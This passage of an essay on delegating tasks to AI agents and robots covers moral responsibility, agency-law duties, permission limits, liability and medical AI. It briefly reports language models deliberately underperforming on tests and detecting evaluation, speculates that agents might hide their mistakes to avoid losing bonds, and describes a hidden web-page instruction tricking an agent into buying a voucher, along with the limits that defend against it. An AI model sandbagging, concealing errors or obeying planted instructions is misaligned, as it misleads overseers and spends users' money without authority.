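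Another difficulty is that David authorised the robot to lift Tom gently. If a care worker had lost her temper and dragged Tom out of his chair, few people would treat this as if David had done it himself. Porter accepts that a human delegate who deliberately exceeds her instructions shares the responsibility, and a robot cannot take a share. That explains why the robot is not responsible for the injury, but it doesn't show that David authorised what the robot did. David did know, or should have known, that a robot that adapts to its surroundings may do things nobody expected, and he exposed Tom to that risk. This is a sound reason to make him answer for the injury, but it depends hardly at all on the idea that the robot acted in his name.

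### What the view asks of ordinary users

David is a professional who can be expected to keep records and think about risk, whereas Jacinta only wants to go shopping in her car and has no reason to think the route is unsafe. By Porter's test, she is still partly to blame for the child's injury if the trip served only her convenience or her enjoyment of a new car. She might escape blame if she had chosen the car because it was safer or less polluting.

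Porter gives several replies to the complaint that this asks too much. Having to explain a serious decision is not an intolerable burden, and people who played a smaller part in it bear less of the responsibility. Jacinta can also leave most of the moral assessment of the risk to the regulators. Even an unlikely harm will happen to somebody if enough people use the same system. A more lenient account might also encourage what other writers have called agency laundering, in which people let a technology act and then use it to fend off demands for an explanation.

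These replies are convincing that the person who delegates should answer for a harm, but less convincing that she should be blamed for it. Anyone who sends a machine onto a public road should be ready to say why. But people who drive themselves to the supermarket also put pedestrians at risk for convenience. If a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked car, it would be unfair to blame him for not walking. And if Myrtle drives more safely than Jacinta, Jacinta lowers the risk to the child by delegating, whatever her reasons.

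Porter would say that the risk from a machine is different in kind. That might justify more caution, but it is hard to see how it could make a trip to buy milk blameworthy. Her test also implies that two owners whose identical cars cause identical accidents may not be equally to blame, because only one bought the car to reduce pollution. The worry about agency laundering doesn't support blaming Jacinta either, since it applies mainly to organisations that use a system to avoid explaining their decisions. Whether people actually blame users like her is a separate question.

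The test also assumes that delegators choose freely, and Porter admits that people may lose the power to opt out. Suppose the company that owns David's care home had dismissed half the care workers and sent him the robots instead. He could then truthfully tell Tom that there was nobody else to lift him. It would make more sense to question the people who left David in that position, although they may never have decided anything about Tom or his robot.

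### Finding the delegators

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to say how much each contributed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it arises for almost any robot. Porter replies that moral responsibility doesn't depend on the exact size of someone's causal contribution, and that it is enough to find the people who made the final decision at each level. She suggests that these people could have a duty to name themselves in advance and record their reasons.

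This suggestion is practical and would work fairly well for the lifting robot. Somebody at the manufacturer signs the robot off, somebody at a public body may have to approve it, and David decides to use it. Tom could take his questions to any of the three. Porter concedes that the child's mother would find little comfort in hearing that the members of three or more groups are all responsible, so Porter wants the people with more important roles to bear more of the responsibility.

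The ticket agent fits the scheme less well. The company that runs it may have taken the language model from another company, and perhaps no regulator has approved it for buying tickets. The traveller may then be the only delegator who is easy to identify, and he knows less about the system than anyone else involved. If the agent's mistake harms a stranger, perhaps by using the wrong person's card, it would be odd to direct most of the questions at him.

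A related dispute is whether companies can be morally responsible, whatever their legal liability. Porter thinks they can't, because saying that a company understands what it is doing is only shorthand for saying that people in it do. She also thinks anyone harmed will want to know who made the decision and why. That seems right, but the engineer who signed the form may have left years ago, and Tom could reasonably want an answer from the manufacturer as well. Porter accepts that her framework could include companies as delegators, although her Standard View could not, because it is restricted to humans.

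*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) places responsibility jointly with human actors and institutions. It compares AI systems with legendary artificial beings such as Talos and the Golem, and finds that all of them combine delegated authority, limited autonomy, some means of overriding the agent, and a need for human oversight. The article concludes that the ethical risk comes from displacing human responsibility, not from the machine's autonomy. The comparison shows that the worry is old, but it is less useful for identifying the delegators, because a golem had a known maker and the people who delegate to an AI system can be harder to identify.

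### Surrogates and instruments

The idea that computers act for people without sharing their responsibility predates Porter's framework. In 2008, Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers described some computer systems as surrogate agents, an idea Fabio Tollon explains in *Artificial Intelligence* (Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky, 2019), a special issue of a philosophy journal. A human surrogate, such as a lawyer or a stockbroker, uses her expertise on a client's behalf, within rules that limit what she may do. An online trading platform now does much of what a stockbroker used to do. The client still wants to buy a share, and the platform executes the trade without anyone specifying each step.

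Johnson and her co-authors treat the comparison with a lawyer as only an analogy, because what a program can do depends on its designers' intentions. Johnson holds that computers can be "moral entities" but never moral agents. In her view, technology carries human intentions within it, which distinguishes a computer program from a hammer.

This explanation fits the trading platform, which mostly does what its designers intended. It fits Tom's robot less well, because nobody intended the robot to respond to a lawnmower. Porter's principle fits the robot better because it doesn't require the designers to have intended or foreseen what happened.

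Porter also disagrees with Johnson about the future. She thinks a machine might one day share responsibility with its delegators if it learned to put other people's needs before its own task. Her example is a self-driving car that abandons its task to help a fallen pedestrian. Hakli and Mäkelä would presumably object that somebody else had installed the goal that led the car to learn to do this.

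Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, holds humans responsible without appealing to delegation. He argues against the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks a person and the self-driving car she supervises are working together. Nyholm compares them to an adult and a child robbing a bank, where the child does most of the work and the adult bears the responsibility. Köhler replies that acting together requires a shared intention. A car can get its passenger home if it aims to reach an address and she aims to use it to get there, without either intending that they drive home together.

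Köhler grants that the car may be an agent with simple beliefs and goals, but an agent can also be an instrument, as a police dog is. The people who train and handle police dogs have established duties. The trainer has to prepare the dog for the job, make sure that the handler can control it, and warn the handler about the risks. The handler has to keep the dog away from bystanders. If the dog bites a bystander because the trainer or handler neglected these duties, that person is responsible. Köhler thinks that the people who design and use machines have similar but stricter duties, because people have more control over machines than over dogs.

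He also denies that a machine's agency changes the responsibility of the person using it. If somebody's plan carries a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander, it doesn't matter whether the risk comes from a dog or from an unpredictable device with no goals. Unpredictability doesn't excuse anyone either. Sending out an armed robot when nobody can predict what it will do is reckless, and whoever sends it is responsible for what follows.

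Köhler accepts that no one is responsible for a harm if the risk was low, the machine was reliable and everybody took due care. He calls such a harm an accident and sees no responsibility gap, because we don't think somebody ought to be responsible for every accident. He would probably call Tom's injury an accident if the robot had a good record. Porter might well blame nobody for it either, but she would still send Tom to David for an answer.

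### Whether delegation is needed

If Köhler is right, we don't need the idea of delegation. Porter considers the objection that one could treat a machine as a tool and hold its makers and users responsible. She replies that, for harms they could not have foreseen, this would hold them responsible merely because of their role, whether or not they deserved it. In her view they do deserve it, because they put the machine in a person's place. Her reply works against anyone who would hold toolmakers responsible for everything their tools do, but not against Köhler, who does not hold them responsible if they took due care.

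Delegation adds something to ordinary tracing, because Porter's principle applies even to delegators who did nothing wrong. Porter grants that the drunk-driver principle already applies to people who build and deploy these machines, because they bring about the loss of control themselves. But unlike David, the drunk driver had done something wrong before he hit anyone. Without an earlier fault, tracing gives little reason to hold anyone responsible for the later harm.

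Delegation may not add much to David's responsibility. Suppose the staff have maintained the care home's dishwasher properly, but it floods a corridor and Tom slips. A dishwasher makes no decisions in anyone's place, so David has not delegated anything to it in Porter's sense. He would still owe Tom an explanation, because the home committed to looking after Tom. His duty to explain the robot's behaviour could come from the same commitment.

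The child in the road is a better test because Jacinta had promised her nothing. If Jacinta had been driving an ordinary car and its brakes had failed without warning, she would have had only a little to explain to the child's mother. With Myrtle, she also has to explain why she let a machine decide how to drive past a park. Porter is right that delegation gives Jacinta more to answer for. But Porter's conditions for blame would apply just as well to someone who kept a guard dog or built a dam. They concern care, fairness and the reasons for putting other people at risk, and none depends on whether a task was delegated.

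## Delegation as authority granted within limits

Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, starts from what the delegator has permitted. If a restaurant owner authorizes her chef to hire kitchen staff at a wage she has set, she has to honour the contracts he signs as if she had signed them herself. If he promises a higher wage, he has exceeded his authority. She may still have to pay it if she had led applicants to believe that he could set wages, but she then has a claim against him.

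Questions about authority apply to software too. The traveller who wants to get to Leeds has permitted some purchases and not others, whether or not the software buying his ticket can accept a task or owe him anything.

### Why delegates have duties

People often delegate a task because they lack the time or knowledge to do it, which also makes it hard for them to judge how well the delegate has done it. The delegate may also have his own aims. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. If a restaurant owner lets her chef hire staff while she is away, he might hire his cousin, and she would never meet the better applicants he turned down.

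Suppose the cousin's job is worth £300 to the chef. The owner has a one-in-five chance of finding out, and would then withhold a £1,000 bonus. The chef's expected loss is 0.2 × £1,000 = £200, so a purely selfish chef would hire the cousin. In general, such a delegate misbehaves when g > pF, where g is his gain, p the chance that the delegator finds out, and F the penalty. The owner could check often enough to raise p above 0.3, increase the penalty, or choose a chef who cares about the restaurant. Each of these has drawbacks, so tolerating a little misbehaviour can be sensible.

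Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day software agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which language models deliberately did badly on tests or detected that researchers were evaluating them. A more common reason for an agent to act against the user's interests is a badly chosen objective. If developers train a ticket agent by rewarding completed bookings, it may buy an unsuitable ticket when it should have asked a question. The company that runs the agent also has its own aims, and may earn a commission from one of the ticket retailers.

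Agency law responds to the problem with duties that apply even when nobody is watching. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, name three of them: loyalty, care and obedience. Engineers can build machines whose behaviour conforms to these duties to varying degrees. (Sceptics would add that conforming to a duty is different from having one.)

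Obedience means following the delegator's lawful instructions and staying within the authority she gave. Staying within authority is the easiest part to design, because a payment card with a £90 limit will block a £140 purchase whatever the agent tries. Following instructions is harder when they are vague. A delegate can also be too obedient. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking. They want agents that sometimes question an instruction, because a slightly mistaken request may otherwise pass down a long chain of agents without anyone noticing the mistake.

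Care means doing the work with reasonable competence and attention. Developers can test for much of this, and fatigue won't cause a program to skip a routine check, such as comparing a ticket's date with the date requested. But an agent that does well on tests may do less well in ordinary use. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that agents built on language models can behave differently when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning.

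Loyalty means acting for the delegator's benefit, not one's own or somebody else's. Unlike the chef, software has no relatives to favour, but it can easily serve the company that made it. Pattison and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects training data for its developer while running errands for a user, which they count as a breach of the relationship. The traveller would find disloyalty hard to detect. If his agent recommends an £88 fare from a retailer that pays commission, the fare may still look reasonable. Designers can build a loyal agent, but the traveller has to rely on their assurance that it is loyal.

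### Contracts, reputations and bonds

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define intelligent delegation to include clear roles and some means of establishing trust, as well as the transfer of authority and accountability. Most of their paper describes proposed mechanisms by which people and agents in large networks could delegate to one another.

Before any work starts, the delegator divides the task until someone can check each piece, which the paper calls contract-first decomposition. For example, "not too expensive" is too vague to check, so the delegator might replace it with "costs less than £90 and arrives before noon". Agents or people then bid for the pieces. The winning bidder's contract sets its role, budget and reporting requirements, and may entitle it to compensation if the delegator cancels. For small tasks, the overhead would outweigh the value of the task, so the paper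 lets the delegator skip the procedure below a minimum level of complexity.

The delegator's trust determines how much freedom the delegate gets. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is an agent's public record, from trust, which is a delegator's own view of whether that agent will do the task properly. A new agent might work under a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a long record would face fewer checks. An agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills.

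Permissions also depend on the stakes. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine work, but for something like access to medical records, it would receive permission only when needed and only while the task lasted. If the agent's reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel its permissions all the way down the delegation chain.

When the work is finished, the delegator checks it and releases the payment, which a third party has held until then. For tasks whose results are open to dispute, the delegate also deposits a bond in advance. The delegator can challenge the result within a set period by depositing a matching bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the delegate loses its bond.

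Sub-delegation makes it harder to know whom to hold to account. If A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, A's contract is with B, so B has to check C's work and compensate A for C's mistakes. B can then try to recover the money from C. In a long chain, nobody could expect the person at the top to inspect every link. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

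These arrangements would probably work best for tasks with a clear result, such as buying a ticket. They cost money, and according to the paper, people with less to spend might have to use agents that nobody has checked properly. The contracts also rely on each party having something to lose, which is true of a company but not obviously of a program.

### A ticket for no more than £90

The limits themselves are easier to put into practice. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation that a computer system can enforce. A delegation may cover only some actions or resources, apply only under certain conditions, or expire at a set time. It may also have a maximum depth K, the number of times delegates can pass the task on. If K = 0, the delegate has to do the work itself.

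At noon on Wednesday, the traveller gives his ticket agent permission to buy one ticket to Leeds for Friday morning. The agent passes the search to a second program, a fare-finder, which can also pay a small fee to hold a seat.

| | Traveller | Ticket agent | Fare-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Anything his rail account allows | Search, hold a seat, buy one ticket to Leeds arriving by noon on Friday | Search for that journey and hold a seat on it |
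| Spending limit | £1,500 (his card limit) | £90 | £5 |
| Expires | When he closes the account | Wednesday, 18.00 | Wednesday, 13.00 |
| Further delegation | As he likes | Once (K = 1) | None (K = 0) |

If S is the set of things that each party may do, including how much it may spend and when, the rule is

S(fare-finder) ⊆ S(agent) ⊆ S(traveller).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A delegate cannot pass on authority it lacks. If the agent tried to let the fare-finder search until 20.00, the system would reject the request because the agent's own authority ends at 18.00.

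The subset rule alone does not cap total spending. Suppose the agent hired three fare-finders and allowed each to spend £40. Each limit is below the agent's own £90, but together they come to £120. The system must also keep a running total, so that what the agent has spent plus what it has promised to its sub-delegates never exceeds £90.

Now suppose the fare-finder pays £5 to hold a seat at £88 on a train that arrives at 10.20, and reports a £62 fare on a train that arrives at 11.40. That leaves the agent £85, so it can't buy the £88 ticket, although the fare alone is below the original cap. It can buy the cheaper ticket or ask the traveller for another £3. The limits rule out the more expensive ticket, but they don't ensure that the cheaper one suits him. If his meeting starts at eleven, the agent could buy a useless ticket without exceeding its authority.

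Limits are most useful when something goes badly wrong. Someone might hide an instruction in a web page telling any program that reads it to buy an £80 gift voucher. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid permissions. If the fare-finder follows the instruction, the traveller loses £5 at most. If the agent itself follows it, the traveller loses the £80 unless the payment system checks what the money is for as well as the amount.

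This protection depends on enforcing the limits outside the agent. Ibrahim and Li argue that written instructions to a language model can't reliably stop such tricks once the model is connected to powerful tools. Outside enforcement also matters legally. If the £90 cap appears only in the traveller's message to his agent, the railway doesn't know about it. If the agent then buys a £140 ticket with his card and account, the traveller may have to pay for it, just as the restaurant owner may have to pay the wage her chef promised.

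The traveller may also change his mind. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program use someone's account with another, the user's permission takes the form of a token, a digital pass whose contents are fixed when it is issued. Ibrahim and Li would instead check authority at each request. An agent gets access only if, at that moment, it is working in the relevant area and is connected by a chain of delegations to a user who has access. In their example, a user called Bob authorises an agent to view a folder of design documents for one hour. When the hour is up, the agent no longer meets one of the two conditions and loses access. If the traveller withdrew his permission at 12.30, the agent would lose its authority, and so would the fare-finder, because its chain runs through the agent. The withdrawal would not undo the purchase of a ticket already bought.

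Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a narrower permission depends on the field. For example, permission to hold a train seat may not be narrower than permission to buy one if the railway charges the full fare whenever a hold lapses. A £5 limit on the fee might then not protect the traveller, and the system's designers would have to know that.

The care-home manager could write a similar list for the lifting robot, limiting it to the east corridor, the hours between eight and ten, and residents below the weight limit. The list would cover little of how to lift someone safely, so the robot could injure a resident while complying with all of it. The subset rule also applies to the manager. She can't authorise the robot to lift a resident who refuses, because she doesn't have that authority herself.

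### Whether a website must admit the agent

The traveller's authority is of little use if the railway's website blocks his agent, and many websites ban automated visitors in their terms of service. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, provided that the agent can prove whom it acts for, because the agent only exercises the user's entitlement. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them herself, and on their view blocking that person amounts to blocking the patient.

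Two further principles limit the claim. The first is that agents should identify themselves, and websites should disclose which agents they block and why. The second is that websites may restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, if the restriction addresses the harm, nothing milder would work, and the costs don't outweigh the benefits. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate twenty times the traffic of a human user, so a railway could limit how often an agent searches its timetable. It could not ban all agents to keep customers away from its competitors.

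The comparison with medical decisions is weaker than it looks, because the patient has no other way to exercise her authority, whereas most shoppers could click the buttons themselves. The argument is much stronger for someone who can't use the website unaided. Authorising a delegate also doesn't generally oblige other people to deal with him. A gym, for example, can refuse to admit a member's friend in her place. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend would be getting something he should have paid for, while an AI agent would never have been a customer. That is true of the software, but the company behind it may be making money from the visit.

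They also describe the agent as a tool, like a browser, and say that websites shouldn't dictate which browser people use. This fits awkwardly with the argument from delegated authority. A browser doesn't choose what to buy, so nobody needs to delegate authority to it. If the agent does choose, the website's operator has more reason to ask who made it and whether it works. The requirement that agents identify themselves suggests that Pattison and colleagues accept this too.

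American courts have considered whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent use another company's website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Perplexity had probably broken computer-access laws because it lacked Amazon's permission, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed.

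The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order eight days later and overturned it on 4 August. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* attributes this to Comet needing a user to direct it before it shops on Amazon. *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*, from the trade blog EcomCrew, emphasises that Comet sends screenshots from the user's device to Perplexity's servers, which send instructions back to the device and never contact Amazon directly. If that detail was decisive, a ticket agent that logs in from its company's own data centre might not benefit from the ruling.

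The decision protects users' agents by treating them much as Pattison and colleagues' browser argument does, and it resembles the old maxim in Norman and Reed's logic that whoever acts through another acts himself. This may not always help the user, because if he is the one accessing the website, he may also be the one breaking its terms of service. The court did not settle such matters, and Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that it limited its ruling to the facts before it. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the injunction, so Amazon could still win the lawsuit.

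A narrower right than Pattison and colleagues' might be easier for websites to accept. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use the account for her, with four restrictions:

- It is revocable, so she can end the proxy's access at any time.
- It is identity-preserving, which means that she remains the account holder and the proxy only represents her.
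- It is limited in scope to what she could already do and has authorised.
- It is specific to the mode of use. It concerns whether a person or a program operates the account, and gives no new access to the platform's data or systems.

Zhang and Xu compare three ways of allocating control. If the platform can exclude any agent, it has what economists call hold-up power. Suppose a company would have to spend £60,000 to make its agent work with the railway's website, and would then earn £100,000. Once the company has spent the money, the railway can demand half the earnings in return for access. The company would then lose £10,000 overall, so it won't start if it foresees this. If users can bring in any agent, the company can safely invest, but it has too little reason to spend money on preventing harm to the railway or to other passengers.

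Zhang and Xu prefer certified delegation. An agent that keeps its expected risk below a set threshold gets access, and the platform can't refuse it merely for being automated, but it can exclude agents that exceed the threshold. In simulations with 14 versions of their model, agent companies always invested less when the platform had full control, and the best certification rule beat both alternatives in 13. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the results show that certification can work in the model but don't measure how much benefit it would bring on a real website.

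Much would depend on who certifies the agents. A platform knows its own systems best but might refuse to certify its competitors' agents, while a government office could be too slow. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision where platforms compete with the agents. They would also certify agents for particular tasks, so that permission to compare fares would not include permission to pay. The standard would be stricter for a messaging app than for a shop, because an agent that reads a user's messages also reads those from friends who never authorised it.

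### What the law expects of the delegator

Gabison and Xian ask how American law would deal with harm caused by language-model agents. They think these agents can't give the genuine agreement that an agency relationship requires from both sides. The law therefore can't simply treat the software as a legal agent, but the rules for human delegates still suggest what courts might expect of people who delegate to it.

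A delegator can be liable for negligent selection if she fails to take reasonable care in choosing a delegate and a third party is harmed as a result. The care-home manager would risk this liability if she had bought the lifting robot without reading its safety record. A delegator can also be liable for negligent supervision, and how much supervision she owes depends on how dangerous the task is. Gabison and Xian contrast an agent that plans a public library and orders the building materials with one that books a holiday. They think that when an agent picks its own sub-delegates, a court would be more likely to ask whether the delegator supervised the agent properly than whether she chose well.

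Vicarious liability goes further by making an employer pay for wrongs that her employees commit in the course of their work, even if she was careful. Gabison and Xian assume that delegators control their agents closely enough for this rule to apply. The rule is hard to apply to robots, though, because it normally requires that the employee did something wrong, and a robot can't be negligent in law. A court would have to ask whether a person who moved as the robot did would have been negligent.

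The injured person could instead sue the manufacturer for a defective product, often without having to prove carelessness. Many legal scholars favour this for AI, partly because users can't easily find or fix defects. Gabison and Xian expect the law to increasingly treat more autonomous agents as services, where liability usually depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. They also report the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Providers may object that they can't predict what users will do with an agent, and would like to divide the risk by contract. Such contracts are reasonable between two companies, but the traveller will probably accept whatever terms appear on his screen.

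*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned an airline that had delegated customer service to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

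The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But Gabison and Xian also expect attempts to treat AI systems as separate legal entities to fail. That seems right, because a company that could blame its chatbot would profit from the chatbot's sales without paying for its mistakes.

The delegator is sometimes the wrong person to hold liable. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat of some self-driving cars the "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, she is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives. She keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and she loses the immunity if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for keeping the car to the required standard.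 The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

(Gabison and Xian cite the Act as an example of a government shielding AI providers, but the immunity protects the user.) In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so these rules are still mostly a plan. They would treat Jacinta, whose car gave her too little time to save the child, more leniently than Porter does. However, her immunity would cover only criminal offences, so the child's mother could still ask her why she had let the car drive.

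### What replaces suing, paying and dismissing

An employer can sue a bad employee, withhold his pay or dismiss him. These sanctions would not affect an artificial ticket agent, which has no money or career to lose. Most proposals therefore direct sanctions at a company. Zhang and Xu would make the agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its scope or fails to keep proper records, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions. They suggest that providers of high-risk agents should buy insurance or deposit a bond before they can get a certificate.

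A bond can influence a company the way the bonus influenced the chef. Suppose it costs a company 30p per booking to have its agent check the date before paying. Without the check, one ticket in fifty is wrong, and customers successfully challenge half of the wrong ones, so the company expects to lose the bond once in every hundred bookings. Checking saves it money if a hundredth of the bond is more than 30p, so any bond above £30 is enough.

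The calculation works because the company wants to keep its money. Tomašev and colleagues require the delegate itself to deposit the bond, which they expect to make it behave rationally. For a program, this would work only if its developers had trained it to avoid losing bonds. Even then, it might learn to avoid successful challenges rather than mistakes, for example by making its mistakes harder to notice. Gabison and Xian cite research in which language models performed better after users promised them a tip. But nobody has to pay the tip, so the research shows the effect of prompt wording rather than of payment.

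Cancelling an agent's permissions is the nearest thing to dismissing it. Cancellation stops the agent from doing further harm, and can be much faster than dismissing a person. Employees also behave better if they fear dismissal. The threat of cancellation has that effect on the company that supplies the agent, because it would lose customers. But the effect is weak if the company can bring back the same software under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues warn that many false identities could be used to manipulate reputations in their system. It would help to attach an agent's record to the company as well as to the agent.

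Sanctioning only the company loses a benefit of sanctioning whoever does the work. A chef who worries about his job will consider what the owner would object to, including things she never thought to mention, whereas a spending limit covers only what somebody foresaw. Making the company liable gives its engineers a reason to think further ahead, but they do it months in advance and for thousands of users at once. They may also become too cautious. A manufacturer afraid of lawsuits could program its lifting robot to refuse residents who look unsteady, even though they most need help to stand.

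## Which tasks may, should or must not be delegated

A spending limit stops an artificial agent from buying the wrong train ticket, and a bond gives its supplier a reason to be careful, but the traveller may still wonder whether to delegate the task at all. That question hardly matters for a train ticket, but it matters a good deal when a doctor chooses a treatment or a judge sets a sentence. Some people think humans must keep making such decisions however good machines become, while others think it would be wrong for humans to keep making them once machines are better at it.

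The accounts of delegation also disagree about which tasks may be delegated. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, any task may be delegated as long as the delegator believes that the delegate can do it. Porter would ask whether the purpose justifies the risk, and Miller excludes robots from roles such as judge and doctor.

### When the machine has the better record

Millar and Kerr argue in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* that good evidence can make it hard to justify keeping a human in charge. Their main example is Watson, the IBM system that beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's programmers understood its code but couldn't predict its answers, which depended on a huge and changing body of text. Human experts can't reduce their skill to rules either. For example, scientists who try to repeat an experiment from a published description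 often fail until they have worked beside someone who has done it.

Millar and Kerr would call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with better average results than the average human expert. It doesn't have to understand what it is doing. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. People ought to do what the best available evidence suggests will turn out best. In medicine this is called evidence-based practice.
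2. When an expert robot and a human expert disagree, the evidence favours the robot, because a better record is what made it an expert.
3. So when there is no time to examine the reasons on each side, people ought to let the robot decide.

The argument matters most when a robot and a doctor disagree in an emergency. If the doctor overrules the robot and the robot was right, she will find it hard to explain to the family why she ignored the robot's better record. If the robot was wrong, the patient lives, but Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, because when she had to choose, the case looked just like the ones in which the robot is right. They compare her to someone who gives the less effective of two drugs and sees the patient recover anyway.

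Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right nine times in ten and a human who is right seven times in ten. Suppose there are 100 emergencies, each with one right answer, and that the robot's mistakes are independent of the doctor's:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Robot wrong** | 7 | 3 |

If the doctor always follows her own judgement, 70 patients get the right treatment, compared with 90 if she always defers to the robot. In 34 cases only one of the two is right, and in only seven of those is it the doctor. If she could tell which seven, 97 patients would get the right treatment. The case for letting her overrule the robot therefore depends on how well she can recognise those seven cases in time.

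Millar and Kerr doubt that she can, because each side of an expert disagreement tends to think the evidence is clearly on its side. That is a fair point about how confident people feel, but a hospital could measure how good the doctors' overrides are by recording each one and what happened to the patient. If doctors were usually right when they overruled the robot about patients with a rare allergy, the evidence would favour letting them do so, and a successful override would no longer be luck. The robot has also been compared with the average expert, and the doctor on duty may be much better than average. So the argument supports giving each kind of case to whoever handles it best, which may not always be the robot.

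The argument also holds only if the robot is better than the doctor, since the evidence favours neither if they are equally good. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish strategic delegation, where the delegate does the job better, from economic delegation, where it does the job about as well in less time or for less money. They think only strategic reasons could justify handing over the choice of a cancer treatment, because a patient wants the best recommendation, not the cheapest. This seems too strict for a hospital with a long waiting list, where an equally good but faster machine could save patients who would otherwise wait too long.

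### What became of Watson

IBM adapted Watson to recommend cancer treatments, and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. Watson for Oncology took details from a patient's record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Officially it only supported the doctor's decision, but Di Nucci and his co-authors point out that a system that proposes an answer can easily end up making the decision.

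In July 2018 the medical news site Stat reported on internal IBM documents that contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). The trainers had used hypothetical cases instead of data from real patients. No patient was harmed, and IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date. But according to Healthcare Dive, the documents were slides that a senior executive of IBM's health division had presented the year before. IBM sold the division to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022 (Bad.Technology, *IBM Watson Health Sold for Parts*).

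Before then, many hospitals had tested how often Watson agreed with their doctors. In an Indian study that IBM helped fund, it agreed in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. The researchers counted it as agreement if the doctors' choice was among the options Watson marked green or amber. South Korean studies found agreement of about 40%, and the hospitals involved decided not to adopt the system. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen also decided against adopting it after its own trial.

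Di Nucci and colleagues argue that even perfect agreement would not have met Millar and Kerr's condition, because a system that always agrees with doctors is no better than they are. When a system disagrees with doctors, the agreement rate doesn't show who was right. For a diagnosis, researchers can often find out by using cases where a reliable test has already given the answer. Treatments are harder to compare because nobody sees how a patient would have done on the one she didn't get. Clinical trials help, but for many patients no trial covers a case like theirs.

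The evidence on treatment still has this weakness. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies covering 23,158 patients. Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% across 26 studies, and was generally lower for older patients and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get. Much simpler programs that follow published guidelines step by step often did better, and one reached 99% for prostate cancer. Fifteen studies tested language models, but only two of them had 100 or more patients. The search for studies ended in February 2025, so the models tested are out of date.

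Wu and colleagues call for larger studies that follow what happens to patients. Until those exist, nobody can say that a machine is an expert, in Millar and Kerr's sense, at choosing cancer treatments. It might already be one at the narrower task of finding patients who are eligible for clinical trials. A British system called MATE found 61% more of them, and a person can check eligibility against a list of criteria. Diagnosis is similar, so a duty to delegate could arise there well before it does for treatment.

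### Objections that don't depend on errors

Many objections to delegating a task are about mistakes, and they no longer apply if the machine makes no more of them than a person. If the only reason to keep a lifting robot away from frail residents is that it might drop them, a good enough safety record removes that reason. A few other objections would still apply even if the machine were that reliable.

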